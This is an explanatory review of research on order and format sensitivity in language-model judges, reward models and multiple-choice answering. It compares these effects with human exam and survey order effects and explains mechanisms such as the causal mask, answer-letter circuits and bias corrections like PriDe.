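GPT-4 favoured the first response and ChatGPT the second. Both changed their verdicts less often when one of the responses came from Alpaca, a weaker model. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's verdicts were fairly steady when its scores for the two responses differed by three or more points out of ten, and unsteady when they differed by one or less. The additive model of support and preference predicts the same pattern for answer options, where a preference for a position decides only close cases.

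Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the experiment to 15 judges and more than 150,000 comparisons. They first ran identical prompts three times to measure how much verdicts varied by chance, and most judges' verdicts varied little. On a set of software-development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict 90% of the time but preferred the same response in only 23% of pairs when the order was swapped, a gap too wide for chance to explain. GPT-4 kept its preference in 82% to 83% of pairs. A judge's favoured position could also change between benchmarks. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second response on one and towards the first on the other.

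Shi and colleagues likewise report that judges are more consistent when the two responses differ more in quality. Their evidence is partly circular, because they estimate the difference in quality from the judge's own verdicts and count a changed verdict as a tie. A judge that often changes its verdict therefore automatically makes the two models look alike.

Answer order still affects recent judges, but to very different degrees. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when the judge had to pick one of two summaries, swapping their order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favors the second response, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows almost no preference. Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the bias. According to *Reliability without Validity*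 (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges tested and also among the most biased by position.

#### Order effects without two responses

Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, are a related kind of grader. They usually score one response at a time, so there is no second response to swap. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found order effects in all five reward models they tested. They had each model score every possible answer to a multiple-choice question separately, and counted the model as correct if the right answer got the highest score. Then they moved the right answer through the four positions in the question's list of options. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. On MMLU, it was below 2.1 points for three of the models.

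They also removed the letters and wrote the options as an ordinary sentence ("The answer is either ..."). On GSM8K, the accuracy of one leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, still differed by 24 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last. Because there were no letters to prefer, this is fairly clean evidence of a position preference, at least on GSM8K. On MMLU, the same model's gap was only 1.8 points.

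A judge that grades a single text can have a similar bias if it picks the grade from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the descriptions of five grades so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose every position close to 20% of the time. When a prompt had several competing responses, reordering the grades changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

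#### Checking an answer against a key

The judge that Hua and colleagues used had the easier task of checking a single reply against the correct answer, rather than comparing rival replies. Most of its decisions were clear-cut, because a reply that names the correct option plainly matches. The bias that makes a judge prefer the second of two similar essays therefore doesn't directly undermine this judge's verdicts.

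Direct evidence also shows that judges work well when they have an answer key. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues' judge had an agreement of at least 0.978 with the majority of the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even the small Qwen3-4B reached near-human agreement when it had a reference answer. Judges are much less accurate without the key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a judge with the key estimated a model's accuracy at 20.1%, close to the true 20.4%. Without the key, Qwen3-14B estimated it at 48.4% because it accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

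A judge with an answer key can still make mistakes, particularly on open-ended answers. On NarrativeQA, its agreement with the students was only 0.67, about the same as the students' agreement with one another. General leniency would have little effect on measured sensitivity, because it would raise the scores under all 12 templates by similar amounts. Errors that depend on the template would matter more, and they may have affected one result on ARC-Challenge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded the same model. If such errors caused the difference, they made Gemini look more sensitive than it was.

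## What human test-takers and survey respondents do

Calling a change meaningless suggests that people would ignore it, but researchers have sometimes been wrong about what people would do. Webson and Pavlick, for example, found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading prompts and assumed that people would not. When they later tested people, they found that this assumption was wrong (described in Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*).

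For reordered answer options there is plenty of human evidence, because exam authorities shuffle options to stop candidates from copying.

### Shuffled options in entrance exams

*Innocuous Exam Features?* (Franco and Povea, 2024) is the largest study, covering 95,873 applicants to Colombia's top public university. Every exam booklet had the same questions in the same order, but the university randomised the positions of the correct answers and which booklet each applicant received. Applicants got about 44% of questions right when the correct answer was at A. They did slightly worse when it was at B or C, and 2.3 percentage points worse when it was at D. A maths section with an unusually large share of correct answers at D reduced an applicant's chance of admission to their preferred course by 3%, for example from 10% to 9.7%.

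The gap between A and D was 3.4 points for the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 1.4 points for the highest-scoring fifth. Franco and Povea suspect that many applicants take the first option that looks right, or skim the list when time is short, and so never consider D properly. Settling for an acceptable answer without looking for the best one is called satisficing.

Guessing could produce the same gap. If applicants know some answers and guess the rest, as in the earlier estimate for MMLU, an accuracy of 44% would mean that they guess on about three quarters of the questions. If those guesses fell on A 26% of the time and on D 23%, guessing alone would create a gap of about 2.2 points. Franco and Povea conclude from other checks that guessing explains only part of the effect, but they concede that it would be hard to separate guessing from satisficing even with an experiment.

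The effect was slightly smaller in Iran's entrance exam for master's programmes in English. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, analysed 21,642 candidates, who received one of four booklets that differed only in the order of the options. They used a version of the Rasch model, a standard tool in test design:

probability of a correct answer = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

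One analysis split the difficulty of each item into a part due to the question and a part due to the position of the correct answer. Compared with listing the correct answer first, listing it second added 0.011 to the difficulty, listing it third added 0.057, and listing it fourth added 0.067. If a candidate has a 50% chance of getting a question right when the correct answer is first, moving that answer to fourth lowers the chance to 48.3%.

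Hohensinn and Baghaei also describe a 1994 experiment by Cizek, in which 759 medical examinees answered 20 questions from a shared list of 30 options. Reordering the list made some questions easier or harder, but these changes in difficulty were unrelated to the correct answer's position.

### Why people who guess choose the middle

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001), in *Guess Where*, found instead that people answering a single, isolated question prefer the middle options to those at the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. Question writers also tend to put the correct answer in the middle. Test-takers' preference for the middle is much weaker in real exams with four options, because they distribute their answers more evenly over a whole test. About 55% of wrong answers in these exams fall on the two middle options, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread.

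Even test-takers' weak preference for guessing middle options affects their scores. Questions with the correct answer in the middle are easier and distinguish less well between strong and weak candidates, presumably because more of the weak candidates' guesses are right.

Bar-Hillel took years to explain the preference for middle answers, partly because a study of restaurant menus found that diners chose dishes slightly more often when they were listed first or last. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), Bar-Hillel argues that an exam question is a game of hide-and-seek. The setter avoids conspicuous places such as the first and last, and the guesser looks where the setter is likely to have hidden the answer. A menu involves no such contest, so the usual advantage of the first and last items applies. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Colombian and Iranian results,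 where candidates did best when the correct answer was A.

Preferring middle answers can also be a sensible strategy. If setters leave correct answers where they first put them, a guess in the middle is more likely to be right. Test publishers usually prevent this by using each answer letter about equally often, but that creates a new clue. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, examined ten published versions of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and found that its makers balanced the letters within each section more evenly than chance would. A candidate could therefore answer the questions they knew, count the letters, and give the least-used letter for the rest. In simulations, this strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score compared with random guessing. A model that receives each question in a separate prompt cannot use this strategy because it has no other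 answers to count.

### First options on paper, last options on the telephone

Opinion questions have no correct answer, which makes order effects simpler to study. Some early experiments found that people favour the first option on a list, which survey researchers call a primacy effect. Others found that people favour the last (a recency effect), and many found no effect. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) proposed that the direction of the effect depends on whether people read the options or hear them.

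A person reading a list starts at the top. The first options set a standard for judging the others, and they get more thought because the reader's mind is still uncluttered. Much of that thought goes into finding reasons to choose the option, and a person who satisfices stops at the first acceptable one. When the list is read aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before it. The last option gets the most thought because the interviewer usually pauses only after it, and it is also the freshest in memory.

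Krosnick and Alwin tested the written half of this theory in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About two thirds of the respondents saw the standard card and the others saw the same list in reverse. These are some of the results:

| Quality | Place on standard card | Chosen by | Place on reversed card | Chosen by |
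|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from fifth most popular to eleventh. These shifts are far larger than those in the entrance exams. This fits the theory, because the list is long and nearly every quality on it is acceptable.

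The effect was stronger among people with no more than a high-school education and a low score on a ten-word vocabulary test than among people with some college education and a high score. The cards weren't assigned perfectly at random, and the people who saw the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this flaw probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

The best evidence on spoken questions comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which combined 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each question offered two options, and about half of the respondents heard them in each order. On average, respondents chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when they heard it last. The effect was larger for questions that were hard to understand, especially among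 the least educated respondents.

Only 19% of the experiments showed a significant last-option effect, and 2% showed a significant first-option effect. The surveys had 853 respondents on average, so the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the sample was about 3.4 points for an evenly divided question. A 2-point shift is usually too small to detect in a survey of that size, which may be one reason so many earlier experiments found no effect.

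### Layout, typos and the order of questions

There is much less evidence about how the other kinds of edit affect people. In *The arrangement of response options in multiple-choice test items*, Soto, Lions and colleagues examine the common advice to list options vertically and note that evidence for it is scarce and comes only from questions with options in words. Smaller changes, such as a dash in place of a colon, seem never to have been tested on people, perhaps because few people would expect a dash to make a candidate who knows the right answer choose a wrong one.

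Reordering the questions on an exam is the nearest human counterpart to reordering worked examples. Sideridis, Hamed and Jaffari (2023), in *The item position effects in international examinations*, studied a Saudi licensing test for teachers that presented the same questions in five different orders. The overall effects were tiny, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though some differences between men and women did. The comparison with worked examples is loose because exam questions come without their answers, so a candidate cannot pick up a tendency to repeat the latest answer, as GPT-3 did.

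### Giving models the same questionnaires

Tjuatja and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models and people. They took questions from a Pew Research survey panel and edited them in five ways known to shift people's answers. One edit reversed the order of the options. Another reworded neutral questions to invite agreement, because people tend to agree with what they are asked. The researchers also made three kinds of edits they expected people to ignore: occasional typos, swapping two letters within a word, and scrambling all the letters between the first and the last ("pvarite citziens"). Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

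No model shifted in the same direction as people on all five edits that sway human respondents, and all nine models changed their answers significantly after misspellings. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to these five edits, particularly to changes in wording, but tended to react more to misspellings. Where both versions changed significantly, the effect of misspellings was 81% larger on average in the chat versions.

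The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models in this comparison. Tjuatja and colleagues didn't give the edited questions to people, so they compare only the direction of changes, not their size. For the claim that people ignore misspellings, they cite Graham Rawlinson's work on how people recognize words with rearranged letters. But someone who can read a scrambled question might still answer it differently, especially when tired. Occasional typos also changed the models' answers, and it would be surprising if they changed people's opinions.

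In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. The questions ask about facts such as sex, health insurance and recent births. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter under every order of the options, or under a sample of orders when there were too many. They measured each model's preference for A as the average probability of A minus 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. On a two-option question, a model that always answers A scores 0.5 and an unbiased one scores 0.

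All the models had a substantial preference for option A, and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" would make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders to cancel the preference, the base models chose all the options about equally often. Real census answers are very uneven on some questions; for example, most people have not given birth in the past year.

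The comparison with human respondents is poor because a person knows whether they have health insurance, while a language model has no insurance or sex to report, so even a weak preference for one letter can decide its answer. The study also relied on the probabilities of the answer letters, which can make chat models look less stable than their written answers are.

Similar comparisons with models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models two-option dilemmas about cultural values and varied the role, topic, language and sampling temperature. Some scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The researchers didn't give the dilemmas to people. Reviewing earlier work, they report that Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the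 time under some prompts.

### Are people's effects smaller?

People show order effects too, but in exams these look much smaller than those of models. The Colombian applicants lost 2.3 points, while *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku fell from 67.0% to 53.3% on MMLU when the correct answers were moved to the positions it chose least. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B scored 27 points lower with every correct answer at D than with every one at A.

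Some of this difference could come from how much the model and the applicants knew. If both either knew an answer or guessed, LLaMA-30B's ordinary score implies that it guessed on 62.5% of the questions. Its scores when every correct answer was moved to A or to D then imply that it chose A for about 49% of its guesses and D for about 6%. The Colombian applicants would only have to choose A for 26% of their guesses and D for 23% to produce their gap, so the model's preference for A over D was far stronger even after this rough correction.

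Exam candidates can see the whole paper and tend to spread their answers evenly across the letters, while testers usually give a model one question at a time. A fairer comparison is with people who answer a single question. They favor the middle by up to 3 or 4 to 1, which is not far from Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option over the first in Ovcharov's test with the questions hidden. But Llama 3.1 8B chose A nearly every time in that test, a much stronger preference than any in the human studies.

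Averages over thousands of people may also hide strong individual preferences. If half of the applicants favoured A and half favoured D, the exam as a whole would show no effect. A single candidate's paper has too few questions to reveal such a preference reliably. Each letter is the correct answer to about 30 questions, so at an accuracy of 44%, the difference in accuracy between two letters has a standard error of about 13 points, as large as the drop for Claude 3 Haiku. To compare one person with one model, researchers would need to give that person many hundreds of questions.

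No study described here gave the same reordered questions to both people and models. The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that moving the correct answer changes people's average exam scores much less than it changed the scores of many 2023 and 2024 models. It doesn't show that people without a clear answer are less swayed by position than every current model.

### Are the pattern and the cause different?

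For both people and models, order matters most when no option clearly stands out. Among people, the effects are larger for weaker test-takers and harder questions. Ok and colleagues found that models' answers flip mainly when the two leading options have similar probabilities. In seven of the nine models they tested, Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between uncertainty and the size of the shift, but their measure covered all five kinds of edit, including changes in wording, so it isn't a direct test of reordering.

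Models resemble people less in which position they favour. Krosnick and Alwin's theory explains why readers favour the first option and listeners the last in terms of limited effort, wandering attention and an interviewer's pauses. Didenko and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't directly apply to models that process text. Some models favour the first option, as human readers do, but others, such as GPT-3.5, did best when the correct answer was further down the list. A preference for the first option doesn't by itself show how a model decides, because different processes can produce it.

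Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still favoured the letter A when it could appear anywhere in the list, and they contrast this with people's preference for the first option. Human experiments rarely separate the effect of the letter from that of its position. Exam booklets keep the letters in alphabetical order, so a candidate who avoids D may be avoiding either the letter or the last position. Gallup's respondents heard the options read aloud, so their preference for the last one is more naturally explained by its position. It appears that no one has tested whether people would favour the same letter wherever it appeared in a shuffled list, as GPT-3.5 did.

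Some of the edits in earlier sections, such as changing the character between worked examples or adding a space at the end of a prompt, have no known human counterpart. People don't read in tokens, so the likely explanation for the space's effect can't apply to them.

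## What is seen inside the network

With an open model, researchers can record the numbers that the network computes between prompt and answer. They can also overwrite some of those numbers and check whether the answer changes, which can show that a part of the network helps to produce the answer. Recording alone shows only that some internal quantity varies with the layout or the accuracy, and that quantity might not affect the answer.

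### One letter, two tokens

An added space changes the input before the network computes anything. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. The network starts from a separate list of numbers for each token, and only training can make it treat the two alike.

Separators can change the tokens around them in the same way. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues found an example in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Its tokenizer kept the letter in "(A)" as a separate token but turned "(1)" into a single token, so they couldn't replace the letters with numbers without changing the brackets too.

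When a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the tester uses first-token scoring, the tester can either compare the letter tokens that begin with a space, or add the space to the prompt and compare the bare letters. The complete text is the same either way. *Mind the Gap* tried both methods on MMLU, and all 15 models scored 0.1 to 2.5 points higher when the space was part of the letter's token. This put Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which led under the other method. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11 points.

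Tokenization caused these gains, since nothing else differed. The likely reason is that white space at the end of a prompt makes the model continue from a split that was rare in its training data. With numbers as labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% by both methods, because its tokenizer splits a space from a digit and the two prompts therefore contain the same tokens.

### Attention and the causal mask

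Each token in the prompt has a vector, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In every layer, a component called attention adds information from other tokens' vectors, and a second component, the MLP, then processes each vector separately. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given token *i*, a head computes a score *s* for every token *j* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

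weight of token *j* for token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(*s*ᵢₖ + *m*ᵢₖ)

The term *m* is the causal mask. It is 0 if token *j* is at or before token *i*, and minus infinity if token *j* comes later. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, only token *i* itself and earlier tokens get any weight.

Because of the mask, changing the order of the options always changes the vectors inside such a network. In the question about the planet with the shortest day, Saturn comes first and Jupiter third. The vectors for "Saturn" can contain information about the question but none about the other planets, while those for "Jupiter" can contain information about Saturn and Earth. Swapping Saturn and Jupiter reverses this. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on all the options, but their vectors already depend on the order. A network could still learn to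 compensate for these differences and give the same answer.

Mathematical work suggests which places the mask favours. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that it biases deep networks towards early tokens, because later tokens draw on vectors that already contain information from the early ones. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a formula for a simplified network in which every token takes an equal average over itself and all earlier tokens. After *H* layers, the influence of a token at *x*, its position as a fraction of the prompt, is

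influence = (ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, the influence is 1 at every position. With two layers, it is 2.3 for a token a tenth of the way in, 0.7 for one halfway in and 0.1 for one nine tenths of the way in.

Real networks also carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer and encode the positions of tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that these features and the mask together often produce a U-shaped pattern, in which the two ends of the prompt have the most influence. Such results describe a tendency built into the architecture, which training can override. They can't explain why LLaMA-30B did best when the correct answers were at A and Falcon-40B when they were at D.

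The mask may not be the only source of order effects either. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses an option without writing text token by token, quotes a note in the code of a model called Laya. According to the note, when five identical options were listed in sequence, their highest and lowest scores differed by 3.59 units. If the model turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the highest-scoring copy would be about 36 times as probable as the lowest-scoring one.

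### Moving the passage

The best evidence that the mask affects answers comes from moving a larger piece of the prompt. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters four reading tests, in which every question comes with a passage. They placed the passage either before or after the question and its options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. The average gap was 14.7 points, and the gaps for individual models ranged from 10.0 to 18.6.

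When the passage comes last, the causal mask keeps all information about it out of the options' vectors, so only the tokens after the passage can combine the passage with the options. Accuracy in this layout was nearly the same as with no passage.

Ok and Lee tested two other explanations. The first was that the models might have lost track of the options by the end of the passage. But when asked to repeat the options, they reproduced 94.7% exactly with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first. The second was that the passage-last layout might be unfamiliar. Because passage-first prompts are common in instruction data, Ok and Lee expected unfamiliarity to produce a larger gap between the layouts in instruction-tuned models. The gap was 14.1 points for these models and 14.7 for the matching base models. Adding five worked examples in the passage-last layout raised accuracy by only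 3.1 points. Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out than they suggest, though, because base models may also have been trained on far more questions with the passage first.

They then intervened in the network and the prompt, with these results averaged over all models and tests:

| Layout | Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | None | 69.3% |
| Passage first | Block attention from the options to the passage | 42.5% |
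| Passage last | None | 54.5% |
| Passage last | Copy in the options' vectors from a passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last | Repeat the options after the passage | 62.8% |

Activation patching copies vectors from one run into another. Ok and Lee patched only the options, in roughly the later half of the layers, and this closed about 40% of the gap. Repeating the options closed about 56%, since the mask lets the second copy attend to the passage. These results are good evidence that the mask causes a substantial part of the gap.

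The effect of blocking attention is larger but harder to interpret. If blocking only recreated the passage-last condition, accuracy should have fallen to about 54.5%. It fell 12 points further, so the blocking probably also disrupted the network in some other way, perhaps because the network was never trained with attention blocked like this.

Ok and Lee also compared types of network. The gap was only 2.3 points in the Flan-T5 models, where every prompt token can draw on every other. It was almost exactly zero in models of the BERT family, which also have no causal mask, but these models scored between 21% and 24% on four-option questions. That is no better than guessing, so they had no accuracy to lose when the passage moved. The Flan-T5 result is more informative, but those models were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the mask.

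The mask doesn't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was at A and 9.9 when it was at D. With the passage last, the mask keeps the passage out of all four options' vectors equally. Ok and Lee point out that the later options are nearer the passage, but the mask's effect doesn't depend on distance. A preference for D in the passage-last layout would produce the same pattern.

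### Worked examples with and without the mask

The mask affects worked examples in the same way, because the first example's vectors can't contain any information about the later ones. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared models that apply the causal mask to the prompt with models that don't. They tested each question with the same ten examples in 20 different orders. Of the questions a model got right by majority vote over the orders, they counted how many it got wrong in at least one order. SST-5 is a version of the film-review test with five labels.

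| Model | Causal mask on prompt | SST-5, majority-vote accuracy | SST-5, wrong in some orders | MMLU, wrong in some orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | No | 48.9% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | No | 36.4% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | No | 55.0% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | Yes | 48.3% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | Yes | 50.2% | 54.1% | 18.3% |

Comparing Flan-UL2 with the causal models is more informative than the contrast between 58.4% and 6.7% that Xiang and colleagues emphasize. Flan-UL2 was the most accurate model on SST-5 and still changed its answers far less than the causal models did. The 6.7% comes from a model that was much less accurate than a smaller model in the same family, and a model that gives most reviews the same label will look stable regardless of how its attention works.

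They also moved one example through the list and recorded the vector of one of its tokens at each position. In Flan-T5-XL, the vectors from any two positions usually had a similarity above 0.90. In Llama-2-chat-7B, the similarity fell as low as 0.55, and the vector from the first position differed most from the rest. The mask should produce this difference between the models, but the evidence is correlational because the two groups of models also differ in training. Switching off the mask in a finished model wouldn't show whether the mask is the cause because, as Xiang and colleagues warn, performance drops sharply unless the model is retrained.

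### From the right option to its letter

A model that has identified Jupiter as the answer to a multiple-choice question still has to produce the matching letter, C. Smaller models can fail at this step. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26%, about the level of guessing, when Lieberum and colleagues ranked the letters, but 32% when they ranked the texts of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with texts.

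Lieberum and colleagues traced the step in the larger model, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They ran two prompts with different correct letters, copied the output of selected components from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer followed. Copying 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) was enough to carry over most of the model's performance. They describe the process roughly as follows:

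1. "Content gatherer" heads, above all one in layer 24, bring information from the text of the correct option to the last token.
2. "Correct letter" heads, such as one in layer 40, use this information to give most of their attention to the label of that option.
3. These heads raise the score of the letter they find there, and later heads probably amplify it.

The mask helps explain this indirect route. The label C stands before the word "Jupiter", so the label's vector can't contain anything about Jupiter. The correct-letter heads must find the right label another way, and they seem to rely partly on its place in the list (third) and partly on the letter itself.

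Lieberum and colleagues tested this account by changing the answer labels. They had already simplified how the heads match answers to labels, using only three dimensions, with no loss of performance on ordinary prompts. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, this simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers, Chinchilla did badly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference to the heads. If separators affect Chinchilla's answers, they probably do so elsewhere in the network.

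Some of the 45 components are plausible sources of letter preference. Most of the MLPs contributed strongly to only one or two letters, and some heads gave most of their attention to one fixed letter whatever the right answer was. Lieberum and colleagues didn't test whether these components bias the answers. GPT-2, which tends to answer A, provides more direct evidence. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Li and Gao in which changing a single vector in one of GPT-2's MLPs substantially reduced this tendency.

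Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three newer and smaller models, from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one of their tests, the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks for the colour of corn, so the model needs no prior knowledge. They ran the same question with the correct answer at A and then at B, and copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying at the early layers left the model's answer at A, but copying at layer 24 changed it to B. A single attention head in that layer caused this change. Later layers mostly raised the score of the letter already chosen.

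Wiegreffe and colleagues then labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. To track the answer, they converted the last token's vector at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as the network normally does only at the end. Olmo and Qwen at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though these weren't among the labels. Both then switched abruptly to the right symbol, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. Patching also pointed to layer 29 in Olmo. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may determine the answer's position and layer 29 its symbol. If so, a position preference and a letter preference could arise at different points in the same network, and a model might have one or both.

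*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also separates choosing an answer from finding its symbol. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a single "correctness" value recorded at the end of each option with the value from the matching option in another prompt. This worked much better when they matched options by symbol than by content, which suggests that the network has already tied correctness to a symbol at that point.

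These experiments give stronger evidence about how a model produces an answer letter than about why its answer changes when the options move. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model got right in both arrangements, which excluded questions whose answers flip, like the one about the radiator. One observation is relevant to flips, which are most common when two letters have close scores. On harder tests, the correct letter led the others by a smaller and more variable amount, even when the model answered correctly.

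### Traces of the layout

LLaMA-2-7B's vectors also carry information about a prompt's spacing and separators. Sclar and colleagues recorded the final vector of the last prompt token for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats. They reduced each vector's 4,096 numbers to 100 principal components, the combinations that capture the most variation, and trained a classifier to identify the format from them. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for guessing.

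That accuracy isn't surprising, because the model uses this vector to choose the next token, and the right token depends on the layout. When the classifier had only the top two components, its accuracy tended to be higher on tasks with a larger spread. The correlation was 0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five, so accuracy accounts for about 18% and 31% of the variation in spread.

The correlation doesn't show that separable vectors cause the spread. If a bad format makes the model give nearly every question the same label, it will shift all the vectors in the same direction. That would both make the format easy to identify and lower the score.

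Su and colleagues tested whether delimiters affect attention by having a model find a key in a list and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. The key the model needed had a 25% higher attention score with line breaks than with spaces, a difference far too consistent to be chance. They conclude that a good delimiter improves performance by steering attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

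However, Su and colleagues computed the scores by feature ablation, which removes a piece of the prompt and measures how much the output changes, so the scores don't measure attention weights. A model that finds the right entry with line breaks but misses it with spaces will depend more on the needed key when the prompt uses line breaks. The higher score may therefore be another sign of the accuracy gain and not its cause. To find out which it is, researchers would have to change the attention weights while keeping the delimiter the same.

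In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether odd-looking text disturbs what a model has learned about the facts. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the network's vectors. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when the text is hard for the model to predict.

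On plain statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the statements' perplexity rose, and the same happened in other models and on all four datasets. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version, so the decline isn't just an old probe failing on new text. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. With a non-linear probe, the largest Llama 3.1 model had the steepest decline. When the researchers asked the models whether a statement was true, larger models declined slightly less.

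Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since translation barely changed the perplexity but weakened the probes more than the other edits did. The probes also read only the vector of a statement's last token, so the information might survive elsewhere. Haller and colleagues say that fragile knowledge probably plays a key role in unstable test scores. Their evidence is correlational, because they didn't alter the truth signal to see whether the answers changed. Their edits were also much heavier than replacing a colon with a dash, and a change that small may leave the signal intact.

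## What training and correction methods change

Attempts to remove prompt sensitivity can also test its cause. If dividing out a model's preference for the letter A makes its answers stable, that preference caused the instability. This reasoning fails for methods that produce stability whatever the cause. A majority vote over all 24 orders of four options, for example, gives the same answer however a tester lists the options, because the same 24 prompts go into every vote. It is therefore worth checking which part of the problem a method removes.

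### Dividing out the letter preference

Asking a model to be fair doesn't help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the imbalance between its letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1. Their own correction, PriDe, leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the output. It relies on their simple model, in which support for an option and preference for its letter multiply. It works like this:

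1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one once for every rotation of its options.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option has stood at every letter once, so support adds the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages must come from the letters.
3. Convert the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and average these over the sampled questions. The result is the model's letter preference.
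4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and choose the largest result.

The method needs no correct answers. With four options and a 5% sample, it takes only 15% more runs than an ordinary test.

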